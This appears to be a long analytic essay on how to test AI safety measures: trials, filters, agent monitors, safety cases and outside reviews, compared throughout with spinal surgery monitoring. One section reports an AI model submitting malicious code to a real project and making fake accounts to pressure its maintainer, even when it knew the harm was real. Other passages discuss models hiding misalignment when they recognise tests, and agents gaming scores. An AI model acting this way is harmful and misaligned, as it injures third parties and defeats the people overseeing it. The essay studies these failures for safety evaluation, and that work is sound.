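A drug stays the same throughout a trial, but an AI model can change during a study. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that while the team was designing a cybersecurity study, a model kept its name but began refusing more requests, and the earlier version was no longer available. If everyone in the AI group gets an update at the same time, the comparison stays fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. This happened in the laboratory trial, where participants received GPT-5 on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so the result can't be attributed to any single model. Updating only some of the AI group is a worse problem, because its members then no longer receive the same treatment.

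Control groups are also hard to keep away from AI. Almost anyone can open a chatbot, whereas a patient who gets a placebo can't easily obtain the real drug. If 40% of a control group used AI as effectively as the treatment group, the trial would measure only 60% of the true effect and would need about 2.8 times as many people to detect it. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the participants' devices and on the network. Only 4 of the 76 people in the control group later reported occasional use, and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions. Such control is possible in a closed laboratory but much harder in an office or a school, where people share what they learn.

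The participants' skill with AI changes too. Someone new to chatbots may gain little from one today but much more after six months of practice. A trial estimates what people can do with AI now, while a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know what they could do with it after several years of use. Participants also know whether they have AI, so their expectations can affect how hard they try. In the laboratory trial, people without AI became more convinced over the weeks that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less convinced that it was helping.

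*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026) addresses many of these problems with 33 guidelines under five principles. Four of the principles come from an established social science framework and concern whether the outcome measures what researchers think it measures, whether AI caused the difference, whether the result applies elsewhere, and whether the statistics support the claim. The fifth is that outsiders should be able to check and repeat the work. The guidelines include fixing the model version, watching for AI use in the control group, and assigning whole teams to the same group when colleagues would otherwise share the tool.

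The guidelines set a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05. The stated reason is that false positives in a young field set bad precedents. If AI had no effect, a significant difference would arise by chance in at most 1 trial in 200. The stricter level requires about 70% more participants for the same power. METR's finding that AI slowed programmers down would not meet this level, since its confidence interval of 2% to 39% corresponds to a P value of about 0.03. In the laboratory trial, the clearest advantage for AI was in growing cells, among people who attended nearly every session. That result had a P value of 0.025, so it would count as suggestive evidence.

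A strict threshold makes sense for judging a company's claim that its safety measure works, but it is risky when testing whether a model is dangerous, because missing a real hazard can do more harm than a false alarm. The guidelines partly allow for this by recommending that researchers report effect sizes and intervals and grade the strength of the evidence. For the laboratory trial, a cautious reader would look at the upper end of the interval, a 2.6-fold increase, before the P value.

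*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) goes further and rejects formal hypothesis tests for uplift studies. It argues that regulators and designers do not currently use these studies to make a single yes-or-no decision, so researchers should describe how AI changes people's behaviour. That is good advice for a small study, and the step-by-step records in the laboratory trial were more informative than the nine completions. But AI companies have committed to risk thresholds that depend on evaluations, and they will eventually have to decide whether a threshold has been crossed.

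*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out 33 guidelines but acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research. The guidelines cover only trials that assign people to AI access, which leaves out most experiments on safety measures themselves.

### Switching a safeguard on and off

Few if any published trials have switched a filter off for randomly chosen users. Anthropic's test of its Constitutional Classifiers compared a model with and without filters, but used machine-generated prompts rather than prompts from users. Companies may well run trials on their own users without publishing them. Three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed were not expected to be published, for commercial or security reasons, and only one of the 16 practitioners worked at an AI company.

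Whoever runs such a trial has to decide whether to assign conversations or people, and the two can give very different answers. Suppose a model without a filter answers every dangerous request, and the filter stops 95% of them. A comparison of conversations would show a 95% reduction in dangerous answers. But if a determined user makes 20 attempts, and each has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is

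1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64.

Among users this persistent, the filter reduces the share who get an answer by only 36%. Real attempts are not independent, since a user may learn from each refusal or keep repeating an approach that never works. Randomising by conversation cannot show which happens, because the same person may have the filter in one conversation and not in the next. Randomising by account is better, though an attacker can open several accounts or switch to another company's model.

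A trial among ordinary users could more easily measure how often the filter blocks harmless requests, because these mistakes are frequent enough to count and seldom dangerous. Studying the rare user who intends serious harm would still raise the problems of size and consent.

### Adopting a measure at different dates

Companies seldom give a new safeguard to everyone on the same day. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues considers this an underused opportunity for experiments, because choosing the order at random would take little extra effort. Those still waiting would serve as the control group, and nobody would lose a protection they already had.

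Suppose 12 organisations agree to adopt a monitor for their AI agents, with three starting each quarter in random order. Researchers could compare incidents in each quarter between the organisations that have the monitor and those that don't yet. Unlike a laboratory test, this trial would include the staff who read the alerts and decide whether to stop an agent, so it would evaluate the response as well as the detection.

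The order has to be random or depend on something unrelated to risk, such as server capacity. If organisations choose their own dates, many will adopt the monitor just after a bad incident, and the next quarter will probably look better whether or not the monitor works. Twelve organisations is also a small sample, even if each runs thousands of agents, because agents in the same organisation share staff and systems. If a new model reaches only some organisations during the year, researchers may mistake its effect for the monitor's.

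Counting incidents fairly is also difficult, because a monitor reveals incidents that nobody would otherwise notice. In the Danish oximetry trial, staff diagnosed low oxygen about twenty times as often in patients who wore an oximeter. Organisations with a new monitor could therefore report more incidents while suffering less harm. Researchers would need a measure that doesn't depend on the monitor, such as customers' reports of lost data or the same audit of every organisation.

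### Replaying an incident

The best public example of an experiment that gives copies of a model the same task under different conditions followed the July incident at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). UK AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of the runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs that used its model Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

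In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether it would have stopped if it had been better informed. They took the transcript up to the point where the model was about to submit the malicious code. During long tasks, the software periodically replaces the history with a summary, so the researchers edited that summary. They added up to 16 pieces of information, in random combinations, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet was real. Then they let the model continue for up to 50 turns while a simulator with no internet access responded to its commands. In separate copies, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

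After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it went on to attack in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

The history, the model and the task were the same in every replay, so only the edits and chance could explain a difference. This makes it unlikely that Mythos 5 attacked merely because it lacked evidence that the maintainer was real. The replays also tested a simple safeguard, the explicit instruction, which reduced attacks from 100% of samples to 12% (95% interval roughly 3% to 31%). Järviniemi and colleagues are right to find it concerning that the instruction sometimes failed, but it also had a large preventive benefit, of a kind that no study of nerve monitoring has been able to measure. An operator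 would normally put such an instruction in the prompt, where its effect might be different.

Every replay began when Mythos 5 was already about to attack, so these percentages don't measure how often it would attack in a new task. It took unsanctioned action of any kind in only about a fifth of the full runs. Similarly, a surgical trial that randomised patients after an alert could show which response works, but not how often alerts occur.

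Six of the seven models in the replays frequently attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that an attack would cause real harm. That result depends partly on the wording of the question, since only three models showed a clear gap between answers and behaviour when asked just whether the maintainer was real. The models other than Mythos 5 were also continuing a plan that Mythos 5 had begun, which may have made them more likely to attack. To check whether the behaviour was specific to this incident, the researchers built 100 other simulated challenges and found similar attacks by other models in them.

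The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked in the replays. It also wrote more often that someone might be testing its alignment, so the improvement may come partly from recognising the test. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it was too aware of the simulation for them to trust the result. Exact replays are therefore easiest to interpret for somewhat older models.

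### Training with and without a method

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to compare models with and without extra safety training on a large scale. The agents worked on ten failures, including deception, flattery of the user and revealing private information. For each failure, they proposed training methods, used them to train a small public model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and sent the result to a separate evaluator.

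The score on each benchmark was the share of the remaining gap that the method closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

A model that goes from 40% safe answers to 70% has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the share of the gap closed, averaged across three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean. Under this average, a method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores zero, so an agent had to improve on every benchmark.

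All the methods for a given failure started from the same model, had the same training budget and were tested on the same benchmarks. Chen and colleagues also disqualified any method that clearly reduced the model's general ability, and a monitor rejected methods that copied answers from a stronger model. Because the starting models were identical, randomisation wasn't needed to make the groups alike. Results could still differ by chance in training and scoring, which researchers can estimate only by repeating runs. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, and 26 of those were unchanged methods that an agent had resubmitted in the hope of a luckier score.

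Choosing the best of many attempts exaggerates its quality even when nobody cheats. If 150 equally good methods each had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the highest-scoring one would appear about 8 points better than it was. The winning scores came from searches of roughly that size, and Chen and colleagues accept that they are too high. Their better evidence is from a benchmark the agents never saw, on which the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The selected methods also did better for almost every failure in an automated audit of longer conversations, which was not used to select them.

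The untrained model is not an ideal control, because it had no extra training. A model given 30 minutes of unrelated training would have been equivalent to a placebo. But the scores kept rising while the budget stayed the same, so extra training alone is an unlikely explanation.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The researchers had up to eight hours to write a proposal but could not test and improve it, so this result mostly shows the value of making many attempts. In a more even comparison, 30 agent runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agent chose its own.

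The methods still worked on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. In an early study with a much stronger system, an agent trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 to a score of 65% on the audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. These results are encouraging for failures that a benchmark can measure. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements persist after extensive further training on other tasks, and the agents could not work on failures that nobody has written a test for.

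### When a new version arrives

An AI model may be out of date before a trial of it is published. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and stronger models were in use by the time Hong and colleagues published it the following February. They warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that newer systems could do. By contrast, a surgical trial from the 1980s can still be informative about the spinal cord, which has not changed since then, even if surgical practice has.

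A safeguard can also become less effective when only the model changes. Suppose a filter misses requests written in an obscure code. This is harmless if the model can't read the code either, but a more capable successor might read it and answer. Tests of the filter with the old model would then overstate how well it works with the new one.

The practitioners in the interviews would like companies to guarantee access to a fixed version of a model for the length of a study. This would make the result easier to interpret, but the comparison would still have to be repeated for each new version. That is realistic for simulated tasks and short training runs, which take hours or days. A developer could repeat them at every release to see whether a safeguard's benefit is stable or shrinking. Trials with people can't be repeated as often, since each new model means recruiting another group of participants.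 They are better suited to questions whose answers change slowly, such as whether a tired reviewer will notice one true alert among thousands of false ones.

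## Safety cases as a way to combine evidence

A developer about to release a model may have one small trial, several test results, some incident logs and the opinions of its staff. These measure different things, and there is no standard formula for combining them into a decision. Engineers in older industries handle the same problem by writing a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

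### The parts of a safety case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual form of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this model cannot help a novice make a nerve agent". Evidence is a test result, log or other record that supports the claim. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Most claims are too broad to test directly, so the people writing the case break them into smaller ones. A good case also lists what engineers call defeaters, which are specific reasons why the claim might be false even though the evidence is accurate.

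Aerospace, rail and nuclear engineers wrote safety cases long before AI developers did. In Britain the practice spread after 1988, when a fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that offshore operators submit a safety case for each installation to the regulator. Operators would then have to explain why each platform was safe, rather than simply follow general rules.

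These engineers usually work from a specification, list the hazards in advance and freeze the design once a regulator approves it. AI developers can do little of this. As Lee and colleagues point out, developers discover what a model can do only after training it, and a company that builds on another firm's model may find that model changed without notice. A safety case for AI therefore needs an expiry date, or a list of changes that would reopen it.

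### An output filter as an example

Suppose a company wants to release a chatbot that knows a lot of biology, with a filter that blocks answers about weapons. The company claims there is a less than 1% chance that the chatbot's answers will enable an attack over the next six months. It breaks this claim into four smaller ones (all the figures are invented).

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Stated doubt |
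|---|---|---|
| The filter checks every answer | Server logs | One of the company's products may bypass it |
| 5% of serious attackers get past it | A test: 200 hired experts try for a week each, and 10 succeed | Real attackers may be more skilled or more patient |
| Unfiltered answers raise a trained person's chance of success by 5 percentage points | A randomised trial with 400 people per group: 15% make a harmless stand-in for the weapon with the unfiltered model, and 10% without it | The next model may help more |
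| Two trained people will seriously try | An estimate by security specialists, who give a range from 0.5 to 10 | Nobody has counted such people |

If the filter checks every answer, the chance of an attack is about 2 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 0.5%, which is half the limit. The test and the trial both have statistical error, but neither error alone would make the claim fail. The chance rises to 0.9% at the upper end of the test's 95% interval, where 9% of attackers get through, and to just under 1% at the upper end of the trial's interval, where the model adds nearly 10 points. The claim does fail if 10 people try instead of 2, as the specialists think possible, because the chance is then 2.5%. A bigger trial would not reduce this uncertainty, because experiments on the model can't measure how many people want to misuse it.

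The multiplication also assumes that skill at beating the filter is unrelated to skill in the laboratory. Suppose half the attackers are experts who get past the filter 9% of the time and gain 9 points from the answer, while the other half get past it 1% of the time and gain 1 point. The averages are still 5% and 5 points, but the chance of an attack rises from 0.5% to 0.82%, because most of the attackers who get answers are experts, who gain more from them.

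The first row matters because even a perfect test of a filter is irrelevant to traffic that never passes through it. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its filters for chemical and biological misuse and then raised its rating of that risk.

### Seven kinds of evidence

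In January 2026, Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and proposed a scheme with seven kinds of evidence. For most kinds, they also listed what a reader should check.

| Kind | Examples | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Tests, simulated attacks, user studies | Representative data, repeatable procedures, coverage of real conditions |
| Comparative | Benchmark results against people or an older system | A fair comparator, the same scope, a statistically significant difference |
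| Model-based | Simulations or probability models of harm | Stated assumptions, agreement with real data, sensitivity to the inputs |
| Expert-derived | Formal estimates (including Delphi studies), tabletop exercises, forecasts | Diverse expertise, transparent reasoning, explicit uncertainty and consensus |
| Formal verification | A mathematical proof that a program keeps to a rule | A sound proof, and a match between the verified version and the real system |
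| Operational | Logs, audit trails, records of approval | Recent, authentic records that readers can trace to a version of the system |
| Mechanistic | Tracing a behaviour to the model's internal workings | Only the general conditions below |

All seven kinds should also meet general conditions such as independence, coverage, recency and reproducibility. About 40 of the studies explicitly used empirical evidence, 18 used expert-derived evidence and only 6 used mechanistic evidence.

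The scheme uses expert judgement where test data or risk models are incomplete, as with the number of attackers in the filter example. Its quality conditions are sensible but omit the experts' track record, which matters because even a diverse group can be wrong, as the forecasters in METR's study of programmers were. A safety case that relies on an expert estimate should include how accurate the same experts were on earlier questions, or note that this is unknown.

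Lee and colleagues also found that authors often leave the standard of acceptable safety vague. Many claim only that a new system is no worse than an old one, without establishing that the old one was safe. If each new version may be up to 10% more dangerous than the last, the tenth successor could be 2.6 times as dangerous as the original, even though every comparison was acceptable. At most a tenth of the studies connected their claims to monitoring after release, when such an increase would show.

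### METR's review of Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company published in August, is built much like a safety case. One section concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Anthropic concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm is low, on the basis of eight claims:

1. Its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do serious harm unnoticed.
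2. The expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is low.
3. Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from undiscovered severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low.
5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe from the known and context-dependent kinds.
6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from undiscovered misalignment of the pervasive kind.
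7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which a catastrophe could happen.
8. The risk from misalignment that somebody has deliberately built into a model is low.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk in July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

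The doubt about detection is the most damaging. If Anthropic's methods would probably have found the risk to be low whether or not it was, their result should hardly change anyone's mind, just as a clean run on a few hundred prompts is weak evidence about rare failures. The reviewers' agreement with the conclusion does little to support Anthropic's argument for it, because they relied on something close to the first claim and were sceptical of several others.

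An argument that depends mostly on the models' limits will also weaken as models become more capable. Anthropic's list of limitations begins with the possibility that its models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. If a later model clearly had them, the company would have to rely on its safeguards and alignment tests, the parts of the argument that the reviewers trusted least.

METR (2026) had reached a similarly mixed conclusion in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak and suspected that the results were distorted because the model recognised when it was being tested. METR also said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record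 is reasonable evidence about frequent failures, but not about rare ones.

The October review also has limits, and Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not rerun a test or inspect the monitoring. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it but did neither, and the reviewers say the company's feedback did not change any of their conclusions.

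### Whether to publish a certainty rating

The reviewers could consistently accept the conclusion and find the argument inadequate, because they judged the size of the risk separately from how well the evidence established it. GRADE makes a similar distinction between the strength of a recommendation and the certainty of the evidence, so readers of the AO Spine guideline can see that its strong recommendation rests on low-certainty evidence and can object to it.

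Safety cases and GRADE both have to weigh different kinds of evidence. Unlike GRADE, the scheme for AI does not rank study designs, so a randomised trial and an uncontrolled test could both appear in it as empirical evidence. It also has no common scale for authors to report how sure they are.

Anthropic's phrases do not provide that scale. "Somewhat likely" describes the probability that safeguards will prevent a catastrophe. It could mean that good evidence puts the probability at about 60%, or that poor evidence leaves it anywhere between 30% and 95%. The two cases call for different responses, because only better evidence would help in the second.

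A safety case should therefore include a certainty rating for each important claim and for the case as a whole. In GRADE, the overall certainty is normally the lowest rating among the outcomes that are critical to the decision. A similar rule would suit the filter example, because the conclusion depends on all four of the smaller claims. If the evidence from the logs were rated high, the test and the trial moderate, and the estimate of attackers very low, the whole case would be rated very low. The company might still release the chatbot, but the rating would make clear that its decision was not proof that the chatbot was safe.

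Giving the whole case the rating of its weakest claim would be too harsh where one claim serves as a backup for another. Anthropic's fifth and sixth claims, about safeguards, matter only if misalignment exists, so weak evidence for them would not undermine a case that had already ruled misalignment out. A safety case shows which claims the conclusion needs and which are backups, so readers can tell whether a weak claim undermines the conclusion.

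People can also ignore a rating, as most of the AO Spine voters did. If every AI safety case received a very low rating, readers would soon stop noticing the ratings. Ratings would matter more if they had consequences. For example, a low-certainty case could expire after three months and a high-certainty one after a year.

### Evidence that shares an assumption

Critics of safety cases worry that an author can combine many pieces of weak evidence to make a case look strong. Combining weak evidence is legitimate when the pieces could fail for different reasons, but it makes the case look stronger than it is if they all depend on the same assumption.

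Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned. An aligned model always passes a certain test. A misaligned model passes only 5% of the time, provided that it behaves in the test as it would in real use. The observer sees a 20% chance that a misaligned model would recognise the test and behave well, in which case it would always pass. Overall, a misaligned model passes with probability

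0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.24.

After one pass, the probability that the model is misaligned falls from 10% to

(0.1 × 0.24) / (0.1 × 0.24 + 0.9) = 2.6%.

A second piece of evidence might be just as good but have a separate weakness. For instance, it might come from the model's internal workings, with its own 20% chance of being useless. A misaligned model would then get through both with probability 0.24², or 5.8%. But if the second piece is another test that the model would recognise whenever it recognised the first, the probability is

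0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 = 0.202.

| Evidence, all of it favourable | Chance that a misaligned model passes | Probability that the model is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 10% |
| One test | 24% | 2.6% |
| Two pieces with separate weaknesses | 5.8% | 0.6% |
| Two tests with the same weakness | 20.2% | 2.2% |
| Ten tests with the same weakness | 20.0% | 2.2% |

A second test with the same weakness adds very little, and the next eight add even less. More tests of this kind cannot bring the probability of misalignment below 2.2%, because there is a 20% chance that the model recognises them all. Evidence about whether the model recognises the tests would help much more. If researchers showed that the chance of recognition was 2%, a single pass would bring the probability of misalignment down to 0.8%.

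Anthropic combines evidence in this way for its third claim, that undiscovered, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". It gives four arguments. Taken individually, two of them support "unlikely" and the other two support only "somewhat unlikely". The combined wording is fair if the four arguments could fail independently of each other.

Anthropic's experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment of the current ones are probably not independent arguments. If current models hide misalignment when they recognise a test, earlier models may have looked safe for the same reason. Anthropic names this possibility as a limitation, but it weakens both arguments at once. The other two arguments concern how training shapes a model, so they rest on partly different assumptions. An author could show such overlaps by listing the main assumptions and, for each one, all the evidence that would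 fail if it were false.

### Confirmation, numbers and self-assessment

A safety case begins with the conclusion its author wants, which encourages the author to look for evidence that supports it. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that had a safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for 30 years, and had treated the case as paperwork.

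Stating a doubt gives some protection against this, but only if somebody tries to show that the doubt is correct. A company could pay a second team to challenge the case and reward it for finding a false claim. It could also write down its claims, and the results that would disprove them, before running the tests, much as trial researchers register their analysis in advance. Neither step removes the author's wish to succeed, but both make it harder to change the criteria for success afterwards.

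Confidence is also hard to quantify. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there is no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to escape human control. She adds that companies seldom make structured claims that anyone could cleanly verify. In these conditions, precise figures can be worse than none. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a system's risk score of 0.18 is acceptable because the organisation's threshold is 0.25. Neither number has a unit or a margin of error, so a reader can't tell what it means.

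But leaving numbers out has a drawback too, because people are bad at combining probabilities in their heads. If a conclusion needs ten independent claims and each is 95% certain, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. An author who called each claim "very likely" might easily call the conclusion very likely as well. Rough ranges would expose this mistake without implying precision. Where even a range is a guess, the author can say so with a certainty rating in words.

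The objection that authors judge themselves is harder to answer. Anthropic wrote the risk report, chose the evidence and set the standard. It also included its own model's review of the assessment. That review may catch mistakes in reasoning, but it is least trustworthy if the model, Claude, is misaligned, which is the possibility being assessed.

The usual response is to bring in outside reviewers, and METR's record suggests that they do find faults. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from models that automate research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

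For the November review, METR saw much more of the company's private data than the October reviewers had seen. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. It acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. Readers who trust METR have learned something important, but they cannot check it. A second reviewer with the same access would tell them more than a longer report from METR would.

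### Norms for the research behind the cases

Weaknesses in the research that a safety case cites also weaken the case. In July, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposed a code of eight principles for that research. Navaie argues that safety research needs stricter habits than ordinary AI research because it has to show what a system will not do in the worst case, rather than what it can do on average. These habits include tests by people who want the claim to fail, independent verification and a structured account of what remains uncertain.

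The code comes with a three-level scoring guide and four levels of disclosure, so that researchers can keep dangerous or commercially sensitive details from the public while still letting someone check them. Navaie compares the code to clinical research, where common standards make claims easier to challenge even though trials cannot cover every kind of patient. Navaie does not offer the code as proof that any system is safe.

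To find out how far current work falls short, Navaie scored ten alignment papers for five practices.

| Practice | Papers out of 10 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 | 17% to 69% |
| Meets the standard for transparency | 1 | 2% to 40% |
| Cites independent verification of its central claim | 0 | 0% to 28% |
| Discusses limitations or remaining risk | 9 | 60% to 98% |
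| Meets the standard for complete reporting | 1 | 2% to 40% |

None of the ten papers cited a replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its central claim. Navaie concludes that independent verification cannot be common in the field. That is reasonable, but with only ten papers, the true share that cite such checks could be more than a quarter. Navaie also scored the papers alone, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have agreed. A full study of at least 30 papers with two scorers is under way.

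The measure may be too strict for new papers. Other teams usually replicate a result after it appears, so a paper can seldom cite a replication of its own main finding. A fairer count would cover later attempts to replicate papers that are two or three years old. Scoring papers from medicine or ordinary AI research in the same way would also help show whether alignment research is unusual, which the pilot cannot do.

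The high score for limitations required only a substantive discussion of them. When Navaie applied the full scoring guide to eight papers, they scored near zero on a harder standard that requires a structured list of uncertainties and a numerical statement of the remaining risk. Someone who relied on such papers to write a safety case would know that the findings had limits, but would have to guess how much less confident to be in them.

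## Acting before the evidence is complete

Hospitals and AI companies often have to decide whether to use a safety measure long before anyone can establish whether it works. The McGill University Health Centre in Montreal had to advise its surgeons without any randomised trial showing that monitoring prevents paralysis. Its report *Intraoperative neurophysiological monitoring during spinal surgery* (2005) recommended making combined SSEP and MEP monitoring available for every spinal operation with a risk of spinal cord injury. Like insuring a house that never burns down, such advice can be sensible even if monitoring later turns out to be useless.

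### A rule for deciding

Let *p* be the risk of harm without the measure, *q* the share of that harm the measure prevents, *L* the loss when the harm occurs and *C* the cost of using the measure once. The measure is worth using if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*.

The rule uses an estimate of *q*, so nobody has to prove the benefit first. But if the estimate is too high, the measure will look better than it is.

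The published estimate that monitoring pays for itself below $977 per scoliosis operation applies this rule. Sala and colleagues assumed a paralysis rate of 0.1%, set *q* at 100%, and counted only the lifetime cost of medical care, which their result implies is about $977,000 per patient. If monitoring prevents half of the injuries, the break-even price falls to $489, and if it prevents 30%, to $293. Ney and colleagues put the actual price at $1,535 in their economic model, so on medical costs alone monitoring would not pay for itself at this level of risk even if it worked perfectly.

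However, medical care is only part of the loss from paralysis. If monitoring costs $1,535 per operation and prevents 30% of injuries, it breaks even when avoiding one case of paralysis is worth about $5.1 million. Many patients would value it at more than that, but a public insurer with other patients to treat might not.

Published cost studies of monitoring in neck surgery reach opposite conclusions, and the rule helps to explain why. Charalampidis and colleagues describe a study by Ayoub and colleagues that compared $31,546 a year spent on monitoring with savings of $64,074 to $102,192 a year for each injury avoided. The study gave the incidence of spinal cord injury as 0.1% but assumed that 1 patient in 201 would have been injured, about five times that rate. At 0.1%, the expected savings would be about $13,000 to $21,000, less than the cost of monitoring.

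Traynelis and colleagues, who performed 720 neck operations without monitoring, estimated that monitoring them all would have cost just over $1 million. That is close to the lifetime medical cost of one paralysed patient, so monitoring would have had to prevent about one case of paralysis in 690 operations to cover its cost. In Healio's *Intraoperative spinal neuromonitoring proves to be a new, yet controversial field* (2016), Frank La Marca similarly thinks monitoring may add cost without much benefit in simple disc removal and fusion in the neck.

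A later study by Ney and colleagues of 8,413 neck surgery patients favours monitoring. Monitoring added $1,229 to spending in the year of admission, but spending in the following year was $1,615 lower. Monitored patients also used fewer opioids and returned to hospital less often. Injury is so rare in these operations that monitoring could hardly have caused all of these differences. The monitored patients were probably healthier or better cared for to begin with.

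### False alarms and false reassurance

The rule so far leaves out the harm a measure can do. If a share *f* of uses produce a false alarm and each false alarm costs *F* on average, the measure has to satisfy

*p* × *q* × *L* > *C* + *f* × *F*.

At the pooled specificity for MEPs, about 4.4% of operations have a false alert. Nobody has measured what a false alert costs. If each one cost $5,000 in operating time, extra drugs and compromised surgery, false alerts would add an average of $220 per operation.

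| Share of injuries prevented | Break-even price, ignoring false alerts | Break-even price if each false alert costs $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $977 | $757 |
| 50% | $489 | $269 |
| 30% | $293 | $73 |

Some false alerts may cost far more than $5,000. Zanin and colleagues cite a study by CreveCoeur and colleagues of 66 children whose surgeons abandoned the operation after losing signals. Nearly three-quarters had usable signals when they returned to the operating room within two weeks, and all 66 recovered fully. Zanin and colleagues take this as evidence that surgeons should respond to alerts, but the children would also have recovered if many of the alerts had been false. In that case, the children with false alerts had a second operation unnecessarily.

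A monitor that gives no warning can also do harm, because people relax. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes research from aviation and monitoring tasks in which people overlooked problems that an automated system had failed to flag. It also cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. Participants corrected fewer mistakes when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably.

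Suppose a reviewer who reads all of an agent's logs catches 40% of harmful actions. The company then adds a monitor that flags 30% of them, and the reviewer starts reading only the flagged actions. The company now catches at most 30%, down from 40%. If the reviewer had kept reading everything, and the monitor's misses were independent of the reviewer's, together they would have caught 58%.

### Adding a safeguard and relying on it

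People can add a safeguard to something they were going to do anyway, or they can do something riskier because they have the safeguard. Suppose the usual correction of a curved spine carries a 1% risk of paralysis and a stronger correction carries 3%. Suppose also that the surgeon is considering the stronger one only because a monitor will be running.

| Risk of paralysis | If the monitor prevents 80% | If it prevents 30% | If it prevents none |
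|---|---|---|---|
| Usual correction without a monitor | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Usual correction with a monitor | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1% |
| Stronger correction with a monitor | 0.6% | 2.1% | 3% |

Leaving false alerts aside, adding the monitor to the usual correction does not raise the risk in any column. A surgeon who relies on it to attempt the stronger correction doubles the patient's risk if the monitor prevents 30% of injuries, and triples it if the monitor does nothing. If an act is *m* times as risky as the alternative, the safeguard has to prevent at least 1 − 1/*m* of the harm to keep the risk where it was, which is two-thirds in this case. The stronger correction may still be the right choice for a patient who would gain a lot from a straighter spine, but the surgeon needs good evidence about *q* to choose it, whereas a rough guess is enough to justify adding a cheap monitor to the usual correction.

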